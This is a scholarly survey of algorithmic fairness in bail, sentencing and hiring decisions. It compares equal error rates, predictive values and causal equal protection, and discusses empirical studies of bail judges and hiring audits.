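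The obvious ways of separating hiring from sentencing don't work well either. It doesn't seem to matter whether a computer or a committee decides, since it would be odd to call only the computer unfair if both reached the same verdict on every applicant. It also doesn't seem to matter that punishment harms people while jobs benefit them, since a job can turn out badly and we would not then change our view of how the employer chose. And although courts belong to the state, so do many employers. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that these replies are inconclusive and puts the burden of proof on those who think the cases differ.

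He also argues that one of Long's objections to equal error rates as a test of fairness applies equally to equal predictive values. Long denies that a black defendant with a false high score can complain of unequal error rates, because the defendant would have received the same score if he had been white and otherwise the same. Likewise, an unqualified man in the hiring case would have had the same 10% chance of approval if he had been an unqualified woman.

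The hiring case is good evidence that fairness does not always require equal predictive values, but it supports requiring equal error rates less than it might seem to. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so it would also pass an audit that changed only the defendant's race, despite its unequal error rates. Lippert-Rasmussen seems to accept this. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he allows that perhaps neither condition defines fairness. He also does not recommend that judges adjust risk scores by race, since preventing crime and keeping courts legitimate matter too.

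### Choosing by what justifies the outcome

Loi and colleagues think either test can be right, depending on the decision. Fair equality of chances compares the expected outcomes (U) of people who are equal in whatever justifies those outcomes (J), so the right test depends on what J and U stand for in that decision.

| | What justifies unequal outcomes (J) | What the benefit or burden is (U) |
|---|---|---|
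| **Equal error rates** | The fact that the procedure tries to predict or detect | The decision |
| **Equal predictive values** | The decision | The fact that the procedure tries to predict or detect |

The upper row fits a criminal trial, where guilt justifies the outcome and conviction is the burden. It also fits an example in which a city gives families cash to keep children in school. Loi and colleagues assume that the money should go to all the children who would otherwise leave early and to nobody else. J is then whether a child would leave, and U is the money, so race should not affect the chance of receiving it, either among children who would leave or among those who would stay anyway.

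Equal error rates may make the city seem more generous to white children. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 Black children and 100 of 1,000 white children would leave school without the money, and that the city gives it to 80% of the leavers and 10% of the others in each group. Then 77% of the Black children who receive money would have left school without it, compared with 47% of the white recipients. Among the children who receive nothing, 8.7% of the Black children and 2.4% of the white children leave. Long makes a similar point about a cash payment for people at high risk of rearrest, where equal false positive rates would mean requiring a higher risk from Black recipients than from white ones.

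Loi and colleagues concede that their recommendation is somewhat counterintuitive, but reply that violating either test is always counterintuitive. The numbers support them on what matters most to a child in need, the chance of getting help. That chance is 80% for both Black and white children who would leave school. More Black children in need go without help only because more Black children need it.

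The example for predictive values is a company that lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars. After each client has driven alone for ten hours, the company estimates their risk of a fatal crash and uses it to advise them whether to race. Loi and colleagues adopt the moral view that clients advised to race deserve to survive, while those who ignored a warning have no comparable claim. The recommendation is therefore J and survival is U. Fairness requires that men and women who received the same advice be equally likely to survive.

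They admit that they chose this moral view to fit the test, and that it ignores both the pleasure of racing and injuries short of death. Still, the conclusion is attractive. If one in 1,000 of the men advised to race died, but one in 200 of the women, the women could say that the company had misled them about their safety. They relied on the advice, so its reliability matters to them. Predictive values seem most relevant in cases like this, where a procedure tells people something and leaves them to act on it.

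Loi and colleagues mention insurance as another possible case. Here the principle requires that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whatever their group. If women make fewer claims than men at the same premium, this version of the principle counts against charging both sexes alike, as European law has required since the *Test-Achats* ruling. This result depends on treating the premium itself as J, the feature that entitles customers to their benefits. If J is how carefully a person drives, the same principle gives a different result.

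In bail decisions, the right test depends on what J is. If only the fact that a defendant will commit another crime justifies detaining him, those who will not are equally deserving of release, and ProPublica was right to compare their chances. But perhaps a high enough risk, judged on the evidence available, justifies detention by itself. Then J is the risk and U is detention, which matches neither row of the table. Fair equality of chances would require judges to treat people at equal risk alike, which they could do by applying one cut-off to scores that correspond to the same risk in every group. Northpointe's calibration would matter because it helps judges do this, but equal predictive values would not be the test.

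Loi and colleagues accept that their principle may often support neither test. The principle also does not settle the dispute with Hinsch, because he counts people with the same predictive features as equal cases and would reject Loi and colleagues' choice of J for many decisions. But it shifts the debate from statistics to the moral question of what would justify detaining someone or refusing them a loan.

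### Whether unequal base rates can change

Perfect verdicts are unattainable, but base rates can change. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, argues that a procedure could eventually pass both tests if people worked together to remove the inequalities that feed into it. Unequal base rates result from "soft" constraints, such as institutions and economic conditions, which can change over time, unlike the "hard" constraint of logic. Sahlgren also recommends building predictive models for particular places, because groups in a small population may already have similar base rates.

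Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, welcome the idea but think it has limited use. Almost any ideal is achievable if we restrict it to a small enough setting, and a model that works more widely might do more for fairness overall despite unequal base rates. We also need to know which inequalities matter, and they argue that knowing what is feasible cannot settle this. For example, equal base rates for men and women may be worth pursuing, while equal base rates for people with different shoe sizes are not. They also warn against setting our principles by what seems achievable now, since people once thought it impossible to abolish slavery or give women the vote. Sahlgren responded in *On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

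The court with 10,000 defendants shows that a base rate can be worth changing for its own sake. Only one woman in eight was guilty because prosecutors had charged 3,500 innocent women. Suppose they had examined the cases more carefully and dropped 2,500 of those charges. A third of the remaining women would be guilty, the same share as among the men. With the same error rates as before, the court would convict 375 guilty women and 100 innocent ones. Its convictions of women would be correct 78.9% of the time, and innocent defendants of both sexes would face the same 10% risk of conviction. The court would therefore pass both tests, and 250 fewer innocent women would go to prison.

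## Unequal error rates without unfair treatment, and tests based on causes

Equal base rates make it possible for a procedure to pass both tests but don't guarantee it. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) described a procedure that fails both despite equal base rates, and argued that it is perfectly fair. Examples like this have led some philosophers to ask not just how often mistakes happen in each group, but whether a person's group causes them.

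### Two rooms and two course sections

In Hedden's example, everybody receives a coin at random and then enters one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads for anyone whose coin's label is above 0.5. Hedden lists eleven statistical tests of fairness and shows that this program can fail all of them except calibration at once.

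Di Bello and colleagues replace the coins with people's chances of committing a crime. Each room holds 20 people, and the court convicts anyone whose chance is above 50%. If crimes happen exactly as often as expected from these chances, the results are as follows.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of guilt | 90% for ten people, 10% for ten | 60% for ten people, 40% for ten |
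| Guilty people | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Innocent people convicted | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Convicted people who are guilty | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Innocent people in the second room go to prison four times as often as those in the first, and convictions there are less reliable. But a person who moved to the other room would have the same chance of guilt and get the same verdict. The court makes more mistakes in the second room because everyone there is a borderline case.

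In Long's example, a teacher marks two course sections by the same criteria. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and the numbers are reversed in section 2. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and a fifth of the Bs in each section should have been As. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B (10%), compared with 4 of 10 in section 2 (40%).

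Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way. The general argument is:

1. A higher error rate in a group does not by itself give its members a reason to wish they belonged to another group.
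2. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of unfairness because of it.
3. If nobody can complain of it, the difference does not make the procedure unfair to the group.

Filbert's case supports the first step because his section had no effect on his grade. It gives weaker support for applying that step to race, because an innocent defendant whose race counts against him has reason to wish he belonged to another group.

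Long's numbers also depend on a difference between the papers. If all the papers that deserved an A were alike, a teacher who ignored sections would misjudge the same share of them in each section, apart from luck. So the A papers in section 2 are probably less clear cases. Suppose the teacher always recognises an outstanding paper but gives a B to half of the borderline A papers. If section 1 has 16 outstanding and 4 borderline A papers, and section 2 has 2 and 8, the teacher will wrongly give a B to two of the 20 A papers in section 1 and four of the 10 in section 2. A borderline paper has the same chance in either section. The error rates differ only because "deserves an A" covers papers of different quality, just as grouping excellent and good applicants together made a fair university look unfair. Someone who believes in equal error rates can answer Long by asking for finer grades. But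 innocence doesn't come in degrees, so that answer doesn't work for the people in the two rooms.

Loi and colleagues give a different answer to both examples: rooms and course sections are not socially salient, so the examples show only that a gap in error rates between groups of that kind can be fair. A gap between salient groups might still always be unfair. Other critics, whom Di Bello and colleagues cite, add that people entered the rooms at random, so the expected error rate was the same for both rooms beforehand. This objection has some force because Hedden defines the tests by expected rates, but people could equally have entered the rooms in alphabetical order instead.

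Hedden doesn't deny that race, unlike room assignment, is a basis of historical oppression and affects what people are like and how others treat them. But one fair procedure with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require equal error rates. Hedden accepts that a gap in error rates may still be some evidence of unfairness.

### An age rule in two counties

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) proposed an example that does involve a salient group. In Di Bello and colleagues' version, courts treat youth as a sign of guilt in violent crimes, because young people commit more of them. Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in one county and older in another.

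Suppose the courts in two counties apply the same rule and convict 20% of innocent young defendants and 10% of innocent older ones. In the first county, 80% of the innocent Christian defendants are young but only 20% of the innocent Muslim defendants are, so the courts convict 18% of the innocent Christians and 12% of the innocent Muslims. In the second county, the age distributions are swapped, so the courts convict 12% of the innocent Christians and 18% of the innocent Muslims. If unequal error rates were a sign of bias, the same rule would be biased against Christians in the first county and against Muslims in the second.

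Di Bello and colleagues find that absurd. They conclude that the rule is unfair to neither religion, though it may be unfair to the young. If a young Muslim had been a Christian, he would have been just as young, so the verdict would have been the same.

Loi and colleagues take the opposite view of Beigang's example. They think the rule is unfair to the group with more young people, as in the case of the grader who misjudged young students. Michele Loi is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival schools of thought.

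The rule can be unfair to Christians in one county and to Muslims in the other without contradiction. It is harder for Loi and colleagues to say which population to count. If each county has equal numbers of innocent Christians and Muslims, the courts in the two counties together convict 15% of the innocent members of each religion, so an inspector who looked at the whole country would find nothing wrong.

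Beigang's own remedy is to compare only people who match in other respects. The same remedy appears in a doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), which argues that it also removes the arithmetic conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values. In the two counties, young Christians and young Muslims face the same 20% risk, so the gap disappears. But somebody has to choose what to match on. Suppose employers discriminate against a minority, and a court then treats low income as a sign of guilt. Comparing only people with the same income would make the resulting gap disappear too, although that gap is much harder to excuse.

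### Biased prosecutors and a biased jury

Error rates can also be equal when a court is plainly unfair. Di Bello and colleagues give an example based on *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). In their example, prosecutors charge white people only when the evidence is strong but charge Black people even when it is weak, and the jury convicts Black defendants more readily on the same evidence. Here are invented figures for innocent defendants.

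| Innocent defendants convicted | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 40 of 100 | 20 of 200 | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| **White** | 20 of 100 | None charged | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The weak cases bring many innocent Black people into court. Even a biased jury acquits most of them, which lowers the conviction rate for innocent Black defendants enough to hide the bias. If the jury had ignored race and convicted 20% of the innocent people facing strong evidence and nobody facing weak evidence, it would have convicted 20 innocent Black defendants instead of 60.

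Di Bello and colleagues explain how the rates can match by using Bayes' theorem:

P(convicted | innocent) = P(innocent | convicted) × P(convicted) / P(innocent).

They suppose that the two biases raise P(convicted) and P(innocent) for Black defendants by the same factor, and that P(innocent | convicted) stays fixed. The table doesn't depend on this second assumption, which is doubtful because when a jury tries more innocent people and convicts more readily, a larger share of the people it convicts will probably be innocent.

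Someone who still trusts error rates can reply that the comparison should start at an earlier stage. Suppose the police investigated 300 innocent people of each race, and the evidence was strong against 100 of each. Then 20% of the innocent Black suspects go to prison, but only 6.7% of the innocent white suspects do. Prosecutors are part of the procedure, so it seems right to count everyone they considered charging. However, the police could hide a bias in the same way by investigating many more innocent Black people on flimsy suspicions. The comparison would then have to include every innocent resident.

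So equal error rates among defendants are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the main problems with such tests come from treating them as necessary or sufficient for fairness. Di Bello and colleagues try to improve the test instead. They point out that race influenced the biased jury's verdicts, whereas rooms, course sections and religion had no influence in the other examples.

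### Diagrams of cause and effect

A causal diagram has a point for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature directly influences another. The diagram of the age rule has an arrow from age to the verdict, but none from religion to age or to the verdict. If employers discriminate against a minority and courts treat low income as a sign of guilt, the diagram runs

minority status → income → verdict.

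The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(…) to distinguish changing a feature from observing it. A low barometer reading is a good sign of rain, so P(rain | low reading) is high. But pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain, so P(rain | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of rain. To calculate such a probability, one removes every arrow that leads into the feature, sets the feature to the chosen value and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. In the first county, observing that an innocent defendant is Christian raises the estimate of his risk of conviction, but making him Christian would not change the risk.

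Minority status does affect the risk in the income example, but only indirectly. The court treats everyone with the same income alike, whatever their group. An innocent member of the minority can still point out that without discrimination he would probably have earned more and been less likely to go to prison. Di Bello and colleagues find it somewhat plausible that his complaint is against employers and not the court, but they think people who design courts have a responsibility to consider the society around them.

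Earlier causal tests differed in which influences they counted. One counts only those that involve some injustice, such as discrimination in hiring. Di Bello and colleagues think this is too lax. If members of a group earn less because their culture values a modest life, nobody has wronged them, but it still seems unfair for a court to treat their low income as evidence of guilt.

Another approach, counterfactual fairness, counts every influence of a trait on a decision, which is too strict. Discrimination makes people poorer, and poverty leads some of them to burglary. A Black burglar convicted because police found his footprints might truthfully say that if he had been white, he would not have committed the crime or been convicted. That may be a serious complaint against society, but the court convicted him of something he did. Beigang also proved that, under certain conditions, a program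 that passes this test must fail the tests of equal error rates and equal predictive values.

### Causal equal protection

Di Bello and colleagues therefore hold guilt fixed. Their principle, causal equal protection, requires that

P(C=1 | do(A=a), do(Y=0)) is the same for a=1 and a=0.

C=1 means conviction (earlier U=0), and Y=0 means innocence (earlier J=1). A is the person's group, for example 1 for Black and 0 for white. With a=1, this is the risk of conviction if we made a person Black and innocent, and with a=0, it is the risk if we made the same person white and innocent. Without the do(…), the formula would only require equal false positive rates.

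Setting Y=0 removes the arrows that lead into guilt, so race can no longer affect the verdict by making people more or less likely to commit crimes. The combined effect of all other routes from race to the verdict still counts. The principle as worded covers both kinds of mistake, so it needs a second formula, with do(Y=1), for guilty people.

**Income.** Suppose 60% of minority defendants are poor, compared with 20% of the others, and discrimination explains the whole difference. The court convicts 20% of innocent poor people and 5% of other innocent people. Then the two risks are

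0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14% and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%,

so the court violates the principle.

These rates differ slightly from the real court's error rates, because do(Y=0) makes everybody innocent, including people who are actually guilty. If half of the poor defendants and a fifth of the others are guilty, poverty is less common among innocent defendants than among all defendants. The real court then convicts 12.3% of the innocent minority defendants and 7.0% of the other innocent defendants. Using do(Y=0) separates the effect of minority status from differences in who is innocent. But it is slightly odd for a principle that protects innocent people to include the risks of guilty people in its average.

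Evidence that a crime produces, such as footprints at a burglary, passes the test if race affects it only by affecting who commits the crime. Among innocent people, race then has no influence on whether a person left footprints there.

**Racist witnesses.** In another example, witnesses are honest but will testify only against Black people. Di Bello and colleagues call this unfair because race directly affects what evidence the court hears. But if these witnesses never make mistakes, they put no innocent person at risk, and the formula for innocent people holds. The unfairness is that guilty white people go free, which violates only the formula for the guilty. If the witnesses are sometimes mistaken, innocent Black people bear all the mistakes, and both formulas fail.

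Suppose a witness reports seeing a Black man at the scene. It seems legitimate for the court to use this testimony, even though it can count only against Black men. Di Bello and colleagues argue that their principle allows it. Being a Black man becomes incriminating only because of what the witness saw, so in their diagram this trait influences the verdict only through guilt.

This doesn't seem right, because an innocent Black man may fit the description as well as the burglar does. Being Black then raises his risk of conviction even if we hold his innocence fixed. Descriptions of white burglars also put innocent white men at risk, so one could compare average risks over many burglaries. But if the police arrest one innocent man who fits each description, those averages are equal only if the groups commit burglary at the same rate, because a man's risk depends on the number of burglars per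 member of his group. The principle probably needs an explicit exception to allow such descriptions.

### When fairness requires taking race into account

Racial segregation can make evidence unequal even when no witness is prejudiced. If Black people tend to live nearer to high-crime areas, honest witnesses will more often see them near a crime scene, even when they are innocent. Di Bello and colleagues think it would be strange to ban eyewitnesses for this reason. Instead, the court could give the same testimony less weight against a Black defendant than against a white one.

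A rule that barred race from influencing the verdict except through guilt would forbid this adjustment, because the adjustment is itself such an influence. Causal equal protection allows the adjustment, and may even require it, because segregation raises a Black defendant's risk and the adjustment lowers it by the same amount.

Suppose witnesses place 20% of innocent Black defendants and 10% of innocent white defendants near the scene, and the jury convicts half of the defendants placed there. Innocent Black defendants then face a 10% risk of wrongful conviction, and innocent white defendants face a 5% risk. If the jury convicted only a quarter of the Black defendants placed near the scene, both risks would be 5%.

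However, the adjustment also affects guilty defendants. If witnesses name 80% of guilty defendants of either race, the jury now convicts 40% of the guilty white defendants but only 20% of the guilty Black ones. Satisfying the formula for innocent people has therefore made the court violate the one for guilty people.

The adjustment also helps the wrong people in some cases. A Black defendant from a distant suburb benefits from it, while a white defendant who lives next to the scene does not. The court could instead give less weight to sightings of anybody who lives or works nearby. If segregation is the only reason for the racial difference, a suitable rule of this kind would remove the difference without mentioning race. Using race is easier to defend when the court knows that a bias exists but can't observe what produces it in each case.

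*Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* compares two ways of using race in programs that predict reoffending. A program could use separate cut-offs, for example counting white defendants as high risk from a score of 6 but Black defendants only from a score of 8. Or it could use separate tracks, weighing facts such as unstable housing by how well they predict reoffending within each racial group.

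The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that separate cut-offs would probably count as unlawful "disparate treatment" in the United States, but that separate tracks would not. In her view, with separate tracks, race has only a remote effect on a defendant, and the program does not rely on a generalisation about a race.

The paper rejects both claims. In its example, a white defendant and a Black defendant have identical records, including two convictions for drug possession. The program adds two points per drug conviction for white defendants but one for Black defendants, because the police target Black people for drug arrests. With six points from the rest of their records, the white defendant scores 10 and the Black defendant scores 8. Ten points count as high risk, so race alone determines which of them is high risk, and it is hard to call that effect remote. The program also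 has to rely on a generalisation about white people to use the fact that unstable housing predicts reoffending among them.

According to the paper, the moral difference is that every white defendant would have a reason to prefer the higher cut-off used for Black defendants. With separate tracks, some white defendants would do better on the Black track and others worse, depending on their histories. Separate tracks may also make the program more accurate for both races, which would lower the average risk of a mistake for innocent people in each. The paper cites a 2020 study by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who found that giving a program access to race could reduce the imbalance in errors while keeping its predictions useful.

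Even so, the paper doesn't conclude that separate cut-offs are wrong. Raising the cut-off for Black defendants leaves white defendants no worse off, unlike affirmative action at a university with a limited number of places. But it also means releasing more people who will commit another crime, and their victims are made worse off.

People who care about calibration also have a reason to let programs use race, but they would use it differently. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, and that we know only that everybody in one room has a 10% chance of heads and everybody in the other a 30% chance. An accurate program then has to take the room into account, and Hedden would sooner allow this than give up calibration. If the groups were races and the prediction were about crime, such a program would give higher scores to everyone in the group that offends more, including its innocent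 members. Under causal equal protection, a program would use race to protect those innocent people, so a law that only allowed or prohibited access to race would not distinguish between these uses.

Fairness tests can also make outcomes worse. In a college admissions example, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* finds that several popular tests would make the student body less diverse and less well prepared than a policy aimed directly at diversity and preparation would. One prominent test would force the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. In the 2023 paper *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi call causal equal protection a pro tanto principle, meaning that a court or company has to weigh it against any loss of accuracy and against who gains and loses.

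### Whether anyone can change race or sex alone

Causal tests depend on what would happen if a person's race or sex were different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that a causal diagram can represent such a change. In their first example, religion, being Catholic largely consists in holding certain beliefs and following certain practices, so a person who had none of them wouldn't be Catholic. Being Catholic doesn't cause those beliefs and practices in the way that smoking causes cancer.

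Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex is similar, because it consists partly of social relations, such as the careers that people expect women to choose. A diagram with an arrow from sex to career objectives implies that sex would still be the same thing without this connection, which they deny.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the problem for race in three steps:

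1. Direct racial discrimination requires that a person's race cause her worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a diagram only if one can change it separately from the other features there.
3. Race is a social construction, made up partly of those other features, so one can't change it separately.

If all three are true, causal diagrams can't represent racial discrimination. That would also be a problem outside philosophy. In a well-known audit study of hiring, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview than those with Black-sounding names. In 2020 the US Supreme Court described a similar test for sex discrimination at work, which is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

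Yet it is hard to say what counts as changing only one thing. A degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, suggests something different about a white applicant than about a Black one, so changing the applicant's race also changes the degree's social meaning, even if the résumé stays the same.

Some theorists replace race in the diagram with an employer's perception of race, with signals of it such as names, or with any one of the features that make it up. Mossé and colleagues think none of this solves the problem. They keep race as a cause but treat it as a general description of other features, as red is a general description of crimson and scarlet. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, for instance from crimson to cyan, but the object's being red still causes the pecking. Similarly, changing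 someone's race involves changing some of the features that make it up, but race can still be a cause.

The comparison works well because every shade of red has the same effect on the bird, but different ways of changing race can have very different effects. In the income example, if we changed only what the jury saw, the verdicts would stay the same, because the court relies on income and not on appearance. If we changed the group an innocent defendant was born into, their risk of conviction would move between 8% and 14%. We therefore have to decide which features make up minority status before asking whether it affects the verdict. Mossé and colleagues accept this and say the decision is partly moral. Their method requires people to state their choice openly, but it doesn't determine which choice is right.

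Tests based on causes are also hard to apply in practice. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that proving a causal effect generally requires an experiment that manipulates the protected trait. Researchers can change the name on a résumé, but they can't randomly assign people different upbringings.

The objection does less damage to causal equal protection than to tests that try to hold everything except race fixed, because Di Bello and colleagues hold only guilt fixed. Income changes along with minority status, and the formula counts the result whether low income is part of belonging to a minority or an effect of it. But the formula requires that guilt be separate from group membership. In the imagined country that makes it a crime to be a woman, nobody can be both a woman and legally innocent, so do(A=1) and do(Y=0) can't both hold if A=1 means being a woman and Y=0 means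 being innocent. A law against a minority's religious practices comes close to this. Defining guilt morally avoids the problem, but then the court's record of who broke the law is no longer the right guide to who is guilty.

As an alternative, Di Bello and colleagues briefly suggest representing race in a diagram through the strength of the arrows instead of as a separate point. Changing race would then mean changing how strongly one feature influences another. This suits the case of a jury that gives the same evidence more weight against Black defendants. In a whole society, though, race may alter many of the arrows, and deciding which to change raises the same question about what race includes.

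## Measuring unfairness when nobody can see who deserves what

Court records can be a poor guide to who is guilty even when the law is just. A burglar who was never caught appears innocent in them, and a man convicted on a mistaken identification appears guilty. To compare equally deserving people, a researcher has to know who deserves what, but courts, employers and universities mostly record things that are easier to observe.

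### True desert and the recorded label

Judges who use risk scores want to know who will commit a crime. But Jorgensen (2021) explains in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that most scoring tools search old arrest databases for features that tend to accompany a recorded event, such as a missed court date or another arrest. Some tools count sex among those features. A score therefore estimates how often the police arrested similar people again, which depends on the police as well as those people.

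Ability is no easier to observe. A university sees past grades and an employer sees supervisors' ratings, both of which depend partly on who gave them. Cangiotti and Loi call J the "moral ground truth" to distinguish it from such records.

Suppose an employer wants to check an automated interview. The employer gives 1,000 men and 1,000 women a trial period, whatever the program recommended, and asks supervisors to record who does the job well. Half of the men and half of the women actually do it well. But the supervisors give poor ratings to 125 of these capable women because they speak hesitantly, and the program had rejected the same 125 women for the same reason.

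| Applicants the program accepted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Not able | 100 of 500 (20%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| Rated able | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 375 (80%) |
| Rated not able | 100 of 500 (20%) | 125 of 625 (20%) |

According to the ratings, the program has equal error rates. In fact it rejects able women twice as often as able men.

The ratings hide this because the supervisors and the program make the same mistakes. If the supervisors had overlooked 125 able women at random, the program would have accepted about 60% of the women rated able, and the gap would have been visible. But if the mistakes were random, a program that accepted 80% of able applicants and 20% of the rest, whatever their sex, would seem to favour women. It would accept about 200 of the 625 women with poor ratings (32%), because 125 of them are able.

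Collecting more ratings of the same kind would only repeat the supervisors' mistakes. Most employers don't hire every applicant for a trial period, so they never learn how the people they rejected would have done. Courts have the same problem with bail, since they can't learn whether a defendant they kept in jail would have missed a hearing. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

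### Judges on a rota

Economists have found a partial solution for bail. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studies 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges decided between 2008 and 2013. By law, these judges must release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which the study defines as missing a hearing or being arrested again before the case ends. J is therefore whether a defendant would commit misconduct if released.

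The judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who came before the same courts at the same times. To find out how much of that gap remains between people with the same J, Arnold and colleagues needed to know what share of defendants of each race would commit misconduct if the judges released everybody. No judge releases everybody, but some come close. Judges work on a rota, so within a given court and period, chance largely determines who gets a lenient one. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

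*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) gives average release and misconduct rates for the same cases. Combining these rates with the two estimates takes only division and gives this table.

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 55.9 | 46.8 |
| Released, misconduct | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 34.6 | 43.6 |
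| Release rate among those who would not | 55.9 of 65.4 (85.5%) | 46.8 of 56.4 (83.0%) |
| Release rate among those who would | 20.6 of 34.6 (59.5%) | 22.9 of 43.6 (52.5%) |

Harmless Black defendants were thus about 2.5 points less likely to go free than harmless white defendants, and the gap among those who would commit misconduct was about 7 points. Arnold and colleagues average the two gaps, weighting each by how common that kind of defendant is. With the rounded figures above, this gives 4.3 points. Their own estimate, calculated judge by judge, is 4.2 points, or 62% of the original gap. They estimate that 87% of the judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

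The study deliberately doesn't adjust for criminal history or type of charge. If the police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who relies on arrest records will detain more harmless Black defendants, and adjusting for those records would hide that effect. Such an adjustment shrinks the gap by 0.7 points.

The weakest step is extending the curve to a hypothetical judge. Using a straight line instead gives lower estimates of misconduct and a larger gap, 5.4 points. The average gap would disappear if 51.6% of Black defendants were likely offenders and the white figure stayed at 34.6%. Even then, harmless Black defendants would be more likely to go free than harmless white ones, and Black defendants who were likely offenders would be less likely to go free than their white counterparts. These two gaps would cancel out in the average. Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed the data without assuming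 any particular curve. They found a range of possible gaps only moderately wider than the range of the original estimates, and their confidence interval excluded zero.

The label is a harder problem. If the police are more likely to rearrest a Black defendant who commits a crime than a white one, the study overstates Black defendants' misconduct relative to white defendants' and probably understates the unfairness. Arnold and colleagues found a similar gap when they counted only missed hearings as misconduct, which depend less on the police. The study also assumes that detention is justified by what a defendant would do if released, not by the risk as it appears to the judge.

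The same method can test a computer program. A companion study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), applied it to a program trained on the New York data without anybody's race, ethnicity or sex. The program still recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) removes such gaps by measuring how the program's inputs differ between people of different races with the same misconduct potential and taking those differences out.

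### Men and women before the bail judge

The New York results concern race. The same design would work for sex, because the rota assigns judges to both male and female defendants. But most courts have far fewer female defendants, so the estimates would be less certain.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from an experiment that compared male and female defendants in 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff gave the judge a risk score if the case number was even and no score if it was odd. The score was based on age and criminal history but not on sex. The judge could release defendants on a signed promise to return to court or require cash bail.

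| Defendants who had to pay cash | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 41 of 196 (20.9%) | 197 of 747 (26.4%) | 5.5 points |
| With the score | 33 of 204 (16.2%) | 210 of 744 (28.2%) | 12.0 points |

Chance alone would change the gap by this much about one time in seven. These are also raw rates, and men may have been riskier, so Imai and colleagues sorted defendants by how they would respond to each decision. A "safe" defendant would behave after signing a promise, a "preventable" one would behave only if the judge demanded cash, and a "risky" one would misbehave either way. They call a decision fair if it doesn't depend on sex among people of the same type. This is group fairness with a richer J, because J also covers whether cash bail would do any good.

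Nobody can observe a defendant's type, so the researchers estimated it statistically. Even without the score, the judge seemed more likely to demand cash from men than from women of the same type, and the score appeared to widen the gap. The widening was clearest for the risk of violent crime, where it was statistically significant for every type except safe defendants. But only 109 of the 1,891 cases led to a new violent crime. The estimates assume that the judge knew nothing useful about a defendant beyond what the researchers had on file, although the judge had read a police account of each arrest. In one sense the method succeeded, because the experiment compared the judge's decisions with and without the score, which a test of the score alone could not have done.

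Prosecutors may also treat men slightly more harshly than women. In the jurisdiction studied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020), they charged men slightly more often than women with similar case files. But the evidence against the men may have been stronger in ways the files don't show.

The choice of outcome also matters. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation, cites a study in which only 39% of women posted bail, compared with 52% of men. If those rates had held in Wisconsin, cash bail set without the score would have kept nearly equal shares of women (12.8%) and men (12.7%) in jail, despite the judge's apparent leniency towards women.

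### Changing only the name

In audit studies of hiring, researchers avoid having to measure merit by inventing the applicants. However merit is defined, a résumé has the same amount of it under a man's name as under a woman's.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) is the largest such audit of American employers. It covered 108 very large companies, using about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. Men's and women's names did about equally well on average only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, compared with 1.9 points for the racial gap. Companies that favour women don't help a woman who applies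 only to companies that favour men.

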